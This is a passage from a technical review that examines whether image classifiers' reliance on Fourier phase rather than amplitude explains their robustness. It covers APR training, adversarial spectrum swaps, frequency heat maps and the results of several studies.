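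Accuracy may explain part of this correlation. More accurate classifiers also gave the phase donor's label more often, and Hermann and colleagues found that architectures with higher ImageNet accuracy generally classify by texture less often. Two scores that both rise with accuracy will correlate even if they measure unrelated abilities. Both tests also use distorted pictures, so a classifier that is robust to distortion could score well on both.

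The ResNet-50s of Hermann and colleagues would make a better test, because their shape bias rose while their accuracy fell. If they also predicted the phase donor's class more often, higher accuracy could not explain the increase.

A result from Geirhos and colleagues counts against a simple link between phase and shape. If phase meant shape, phase noise should harm a network trained to prefer shape more than it harms an ordinary one. Yet the ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures did better than the ordinary one on almost every distortion they tried, including phase noise, and did worse only on blur. This is not a clean refutation, because training on thousands of painting styles may have made the network more tolerant of odd pictures in general.

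### The amplitude and phase of an outline

In *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024) apply the terms "amplitude" and "phase" to shape itself. They describe the outlines of black animal silhouettes by Fourier descriptors, which are usually computed by marking points at even steps along the outline, writing each as a complex number x + iy, and taking the Fourier transform of the list. Low frequencies describe the overall form and high frequencies the small bumps.

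The Fourier descriptors of an outline are different quantities from the amplitudes and phases of an image. A circle centred on the origin has only one non-zero descriptor, while a picture of a black disc contains waves of many frequencies. Filling a silhouette with stripes changes the image's amplitude spectrum but not the outline descriptors. Turning the silhouette on its side rotates the image's amplitude spectrum but doesn't change the amplitudes of the outline descriptors.

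Baker and colleagues asked 68 people and three networks to sort altered silhouettes into nine kinds of animal. In one version, they deleted all outline frequencies above a limit, which gives smooth shapes. In another, they kept the amplitudes and randomised the phases. People did slightly worse on the second version than on the first, but the networks did much better.

Baker and colleagues made a third version, with random phases and standard amplitudes that carried no information about the animal, because unusually smooth outlines might simply have confused the networks. The two transformers did worse on this version than on the one with the animal's own amplitudes, which indicates that they use the amplitudes of the outline. The study reports no such drop for the convolutional network, a ResNet-50. Even for the transformers, the result does not support equating amplitude with texture, because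 a black silhouette has no surface texture and the amplitudes of its outline are part of its shape.

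## Whether relying on phase makes a classifier robust

Chen and colleagues argued that a classifier would keep working on noisy, foggy or unfamiliar pictures if it relied less on amplitude and more on phase. They based a training method, amplitude-phase recombination (APR), on this argument. APR improved several measures of robustness, but it is harder to show that it did so by making networks rely on phase.

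### Training on recombined pictures

The two-image form, APR-P (P for "pair"), works on each batch of training pictures:

1. Give each picture a random partner by shuffling a copy of the batch.
2. Compute the Fourier transforms of the picture and its partner.
3. Combine the picture's phase with the partner's amplitude, and transform back.
4. Train the network to give the mixture the label of the picture that supplied the phase.

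For a picture x with partner z, the new training picture is

inverse transform of A(z) · exp(i × φ(x)), with the label of x.

The network is also trained on ordinary pictures. In the mixtures, the same phase appears with different amplitudes, so amplitude no longer predicts the label.

The single-image form, APR-S, makes two randomly altered versions of the same picture and combines the phase of one with the amplitude of the other. The alterations come from AugMix and include rotating, shearing and shifting the picture and reducing the number of brightness levels. Chen and colleagues left out changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness because these might overlap with the corruptions in the tests.

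Only APR-P trains the network to ignore amplitude. In APR-S the phase and amplitude spectra come from the same object, so the amplitude still carries information about the class.

### Results from 2021

| Training method | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Corruption score on ImageNet-C | AUROC for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0% | 80.6 | 88.1 |
| APR-P | 19.7% | 69.3 | 93.1 |
| APR-S | 12.2% | 70.5 | 91.3 |
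| APR-P and APR-S together | 10.0% | 65.0 | 94.7 |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 68.4 | not reported |

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are test sets with 15 common corruptions at five severities each. The CIFAR-10-C column gives the average error of four networks. The ImageNet-C score is a ResNet-50's error on each corruption divided by that of AlexNet, an older network, averaged over the 15 corruptions. A score of 100 means as many errors as AlexNet, and lower is better. AUROC is the probability, in percent, that a network is more confident about a random familiar picture than about a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50. The AUROC figures are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images.

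On ordinary pictures, the combined method lowered error from 5.4 to 4.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and raised it only slightly on ImageNet, from 23.9 to 24.4 percent.

The gain against adversarial pictures was much smaller. Chen and colleagues added APR to adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial pictures with their correct labels. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of different attacks, rose from 43.2 to 45.7 percent.

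These scores are now out of date. Even in 2021, a rival training method called DeepAugment scored 63.1 on ImageNet-C without APR and 57.5 with it. Larger training sets have also changed what counts as a good result, as Geirhos and colleagues showed by comparing two ResNet-50s. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone is therefore no longer a good guide to how robust a classifier can be.

Researchers still use the idea behind APR, but sometimes for other purposes. *PhaseCLIP* (Catal, Gumus and Ünlü, 2026) adds small frequency modules to CLIP, a large model trained on captioned images, and leaves CLIP itself unchanged. On aerial and satellite pictures, using phase as well as amplitude raised mean accuracy from 82.36 to 84.28 percent. This gain is in learning a task from a few labelled examples, not in robustness. Like many earlier papers, *PhaseCLIP* cites the 2021 work for the claim that convolutional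 networks rely disproportionately on amplitude.

### Recombining clean and adversarial pictures

In their 2022 paper, Tan and colleagues took the amplitudes for the swap from an adversarial copy of the picture instead of an unrelated one. For a clean picture x and its adversarial copy x′, they built two kinds of training picture:

adversarial amplitude: inverse transform of A(x′) · exp(i × φ(x))

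adversarial phase: inverse transform of A(x) · exp(i × φ(x′))

They expected adversarial amplitude to teach a network to trust phase, and adversarial phase to teach it to lean on amplitude.

They made the adversarial copies with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel once, by the full amount allowed, in the direction that raises the network's error. They tested with projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack that takes many steps and recomputes the direction each time. The "l-infinity" limit on the change to each pixel value was again 8 out of 255. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results were as follows:

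| Training pictures | Ordinary pictures | l-infinity PGD attack | Most severe corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.8% | 0.0% | 80.9% |
| APR (both forms) | 94.6% | 0.3% | 85.9% |
| Clean and adversarial | 93.3% | 3.4% | 83.7% |
| Clean and adversarial amplitude | 92.8% | 30.6% | 84.9% |
| Clean and adversarial phase | 89.1% | 33.5% | 82.9% |

On its own, APR gives almost no protection against PGD, although it is the best of the five methods on corruptions. If relying on phase made a network resist attacks, adversarial amplitude should also have given better protection than adversarial phase. It gave slightly worse protection, both here and in the two other network designs in the experiment. The order matched the prediction only on corruptions.

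The 3.4 percent in the third row is a poor baseline because that network had learned to resist one attack and nothing stronger, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. It still classified 87.4 percent of FGSM pictures correctly. When Tan and colleagues used PGD during training as well, the ResNet-18 scored 53.9 percent with ordinary adversarial pictures, 47.9 with adversarial amplitude and 44.0 with adversarial phase. So both swaps prevented the overfitting, but neither improved on ordinary adversarial training that did not overfit in this way.

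In a 2023 paper, Tan and colleagues reported the opposite for a ResNet-50. They again mixed clean pictures with one other kind and trained with PGD. Accuracy under attack was 54.3 percent with ordinary adversarial pictures, 60.4 with adversarial amplitude and 56.8 with adversarial phase. Adversarial amplitude also raised accuracy on ordinary pictures from 84.7 to 89.3 percent and on corrupted ones from 80.8 to 85.7. On CIFAR-100, when they trained without clean pictures, its advantage under attack nearly disappeared (21.1 percent against 20.8).

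The two papers used different networks and different attacks. The 2022 test used a step size of 0.1. Taken literally, that is about three times the total change allowed (8/255, or about 0.03), so every step would overshoot. The 2023 test used steps of 2/255. Neither paper used AutoAttack, and a defence that holds against one attack may fail against another.

Tan and colleagues also found less benefit than Chen and colleagues from adding APR to adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD went from 44.4 percent to 44.7 with APR-P and 43.6 with APR-S. With TRADES, another form of adversarial training, it fell from 43.1 percent to 33.9 with APR-P and 30.8 with APR-S.

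A side experiment in both papers bears more directly on why ordinary networks fail. Tan and colleagues tested networks trained only on clean pictures on the swapped pictures. A ResNet-18 misclassified 5.2 percent of clean pictures and 99.9 percent of PGD pictures. It misclassified 37.8 percent of pictures with only the adversarial amplitude and 76.4 percent of those with only the adversarial phase. The error rates of two other networks followed the same order.

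This counts against Chen and colleagues' view that networks fail on such pictures because they depend on amplitude. The comparison is also fairer than a swap between two photographs, where exchanging phases usually changes the pixels much more than exchanging amplitudes does. A small random change to a Fourier coefficient is, on average, as large in the direction that alters its amplitude as in the perpendicular direction, which alters its phase. Adversarial changes are not random, so the two parts are only approximately equal in size, but the phase part evidently contributed more to the failures.

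Adversarial phase may have protected the ResNet-18 slightly better in 2022 because pictures with adversarial phase keep more of the attack's strength, and so train the network better to resist it. Both swaps still weaken the attack, and Tan and colleagues cite other work in which milder attacks during training improved accuracy on clean or corrupted pictures. Milder attacks could therefore explain the 2023 gains on those pictures, but they are unlikely to explain the higher accuracy under PGD.

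### Swapping amplitudes between domains

A network may also fail because its test pictures come from a different source, or domain, such as another camera or another style of image. Yang and Soatto proposed an amplitude swap for this problem in 2020, before APR. Tan and colleagues describe the method as replacing or mixing the amplitude of a labelled training picture with that of a random picture from the new domain. According to Catal and colleagues, it exchanges only low-frequency amplitudes. Yang and Soatto applied it to semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel. Because the swap keeps the phase, outlines stay roughly where they were and the original labels still fit.

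Xu and co-authors extended the idea in 2021 to domain generalisation, in which the network sees no pictures from the new domain during training. They could therefore vary the amplitudes only among the training domains.

Such a swap can help without making the network rely on phase. Low-frequency amplitudes include the DC terms, which set a picture's mean brightness. If a training picture has a mean brightness of 150 and its partner has one of 120, exchanging the DC terms alone darkens every pixel of the training picture by 30. The swap makes the training pictures resemble the new domain in lighting and colour, which would also help a network that relied heavily on amplitude.

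Later methods, as Catal and colleagues summarise them, do not settle which explanation is right. FARL gives phase-only and amplitude-only versions of an image to separate branches of a network. Its reported gains on satellite images are substantial, but they come from a test on unfamiliar classes rather than a new domain. FrogDogNet improves generalisation across several domains by keeping the low-frequency part of CLIP's internal representation of an image. It does not separate amplitude from phase, so at least some gains across domains do not depend on that separation.

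### Robustness by frequency band

A rival explanation sets phase aside and asks which frequencies a corruption changes and which ones the network uses. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured this with Fourier heat maps. For each frequency (i, j), they added one wave to every test picture X:

X + r · v · U(i, j).

Here U(i, j) is the wave, scaled so that its squared values add up to 1; r is randomly +1 or −1; and v sets the strength. The map shows the network's error rate at each frequency. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, v was 4, which changed a typical pixel by about 0.125, or 32 on a 0 to 255 scale.

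Like the one in Chen and colleagues' single-wave experiment, an ordinary Wide ResNet tolerated only waves of the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise or with adversarial pictures greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the very lowest. The same exchange appeared on common corruptions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities:

| Training method | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast | Average of 15 corruptions |
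|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68% | 90% | 82% | 77% |
| Gaussian noise | 92% | 72% | 57% | 83% |
| Adversarial | 83% | 73% | 77% | 81% |
| AutoAugment | 78% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

Shot noise has much more high-frequency energy than a photograph does, while fog and lowered contrast mainly alter low frequencies. Yin and colleagues conclude that training with noise makes a network ignore high frequencies and depend more on low ones, so its accuracy falls when the low frequencies change. To check this, they put a low-pass filter in front of the network. Like training with noise, the filter improved accuracy on noise and blur and lowered it on fog and contrast. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports similar trade-offs from other studies.

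AutoAugment largely avoided the trade-off. It applies a varied mixture of image changes that an automatic search selected for accuracy on ordinary pictures. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes so that the classifier would not train on the test corruptions. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) similarly contrasts changes aimed at one type of corruption, which tend to reduce accuracy on another, with varied mixtures such as AugMix, which raise robustness overall.

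The frequency account fails in one case. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same typical amplitude at each frequency as the fog corruption. The network became less sensitive to single low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 percent. One possible reason is that fog noise matches fog only in amplitude. Its phases are random, so it doesn't form definite patterns or wash out the picture behind it as fog does. Yin and colleagues suggest another reason, that photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can't easily learn to ignore them.

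Chen and colleagues drew the same maps for APR, with a strength of 15 instead of 4. APR-P lowered the error rate at all frequencies, especially low and middle ones. APR-S helped mainly at high frequencies and left the network sensitive to middle ones. Together they helped across most of the spectrum, which may be why the combination did best on corruptions. This explanation does not depend on any claim about phase.

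### Adversarial changes at every frequency

Ordinary networks are sensitive to high frequencies, but adversarial changes are not simply a high-frequency phenomenon that a filter could remove. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) explain why in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*. They start from a network without ReLUs whose filters wrap around at the edges. Such a network does not mix frequencies, so the small change that disturbs it most for its size puts all its energy into the one frequency that the filters amplify most.

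For example, the filter that subtracts each sample's left neighbour from it turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into (2, −2, 2, −2), doubling its length (the square root of the sum of squares) from 2 to 4. The single-sample change (2, 0, 0, 0) also has length 2, but the filter turns it into (2, −2, 0, 0), whose length is only 2.83. Another filter would amplify a different frequency most, so the argument is not specific to high frequencies.

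Practical networks do have ReLUs, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested the prediction by adding one fixed wave to every picture. With pixel values changed by at most 10 out of 255, the most effective wave altered 51 to 82 percent of the predictions of four networks on CIFAR-10, compared with 5 to 8 percent for random noise. On ImageNet, a single wave used against four networks altered 35 to 50 percent of their predictions. Changing one pixel by the full range had almost no effect, and networks without convolutional filters mostly had no frequencies to which they were this sensitive. The weakness therefore seems to come partly from the convolutional design, whatever mixture of amplitude and phase the network has learned to use.

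On ImageNet, the networks were most sensitive to frequencies in the middle of the spectrum. Tsuzuku and Sato examined FGSM perturbations on the smaller datasets and found that most of their energy was at the frequencies the network was sensitive to, which varied with the dataset and the network design.

Yin and colleagues found the same dependence on training. PGD changes computed against an ordinary network were spread evenly over the frequencies, so a larger share of them was high-frequency than in a photograph. Against an adversarially trained network, the changes shifted towards low frequencies. This explains why JPEG compression is a poor defence. It discards fine detail, but an attacker who knows this can look for an effective change among the low frequencies.

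Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that the frequencies involved in adversarial examples depend on the dataset, rather than being consistently high or low, and differ greatly between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that they also depend on the model's frequency preferences. In its tests, networks trained on CIFAR-10 were vulnerable at both high and low frequencies, while those trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, were vulnerable mainly at low frequencies. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) cites attacks that become stronger by targeting high and low frequencies together.

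This evidence undermines part of the original case for APR. The middle- and high-frequency differences that Chen and colleagues plotted for adversarial pictures are expected for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, but they are not a general property of adversarial pictures. A defence built on them may therefore fail on another dataset or against an attacker who adapts.

### Whether phase carries the effect

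Chen and colleagues' explanation requires both that APR makes networks rely more on phase and that this reliance makes them robust. The first claim is nearly certain for APR-P, which trains the network to predict the class of the image that supplied the phase. It is much less certain for APR-S, where the phase and amplitude donors have the same label, so training doesn't require the network to favor one over the other.

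APR-S, which gives a network little reason to abandon amplitude, reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0 to 12.2 percent. APR-P, which rewards reliance on phase, reduced it only to 19.7 percent. AugMix reached 12.5 percent without swapping amplitudes. However, APR-P did better than APR-S on ImageNet-C and for unfamiliar images.

Tan and colleagues separated the ingredients in their 2023 paper, by training a ResNet-18 with the AugMix alterations but no exchange of spectra:

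| Training method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Standard | 86.0% |
| APR-P | 87.4% |
| AugMix alterations, no swap | 88.5% |
| APR-S | 90.0% |
| APR-P and APR-S together | 90.1% |

The alterations alone account for 2.5 of the 4 points that APR-S gained. The swap adds the other 1.5, and adding APR-P makes almost no further difference. These gains can't be applied directly to the 2021 results. Tan and colleagues' ordinary network scored 86.0 percent, Yin and colleagues' scored 77, and Chen and colleagues' ordinary networks averaged 71, so the three groups must have trained or tested their networks differently.

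The phase-only network from the earlier retraining experiment also counts against the explanation. It resisted PGD better than an ordinary network but did worse on corrupted pictures, so learning from phase was not enough to make it robust to corruptions. The unnatural frequency balance of its training pictures may partly explain the worse result.

The best evidence for Chen and colleagues' explanation is in their ImageNet-C results for individual corruptions, where lower scores are better:

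| Corruption | Standard | APR-P | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 79 | 58 | −21 |
| Fog | 75 | 55 | −20 |
| Gaussian noise | 79 | 64 | −15 |
| Elastic distortion | 91 | 85 | −6 |
| Glass blur | 90 | 89 | −1 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 81 | +1 |

Lowering the contrast of a picture multiplies every amplitude except the DC term by the same factor and leaves the phases unchanged. A network that relied on phase should therefore be robust to it, and APR-P helped most with this corruption. APR-P helped little or not at all with elastic distortion, glass blur and zoom blur, which disturb phase by moving parts of the picture or smearing them outwards.

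But a simpler explanation for the same pattern is that APR-P trains the network on pictures with altered brightness and contrast, since both come largely from the image that supplies the amplitude. Chen and colleagues removed such changes from APR-S to avoid overlap with the test. Training on these pictures would help most on contrast and fog, whatever cues the network relies on. In Yin and colleagues' tests, AutoAugment raised accuracy on contrast from 82 to 95 percent without exchanging spectra, even with its own brightness and contrast changes removed.

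Chen and colleagues' network has separate outputs for the class of the picture that supplied the phase and the class of the picture that supplied the amplitude. As they gave the phase output more weight, the network also got better at classifying corrupted pictures and detecting unfamiliar ones. But this compares two kinds of label, and doesn't show that one ordinary classifier is more robust than another because it uses phase more.

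None of these experiments measured both reliance on phase and robustness in the same networks. A direct test would train three networks on pictures altered equally strongly. The first would see pictures with amplitudes taken from other classes, the second would see pictures with amplitudes taken from the same class, and the third would see pictures given only the brightness and contrast of other pictures. Each network would then be tested on pictures that combine the phase of one picture with the amplitude of another, to measure how often it chooses the class that supplied the phase. It would also be tested on corruptions unlike any of the training changes, to measure its robustness. If the first network relied more on phase but was no more robust than the others, varied training pictures would be enough to explain APR's success.
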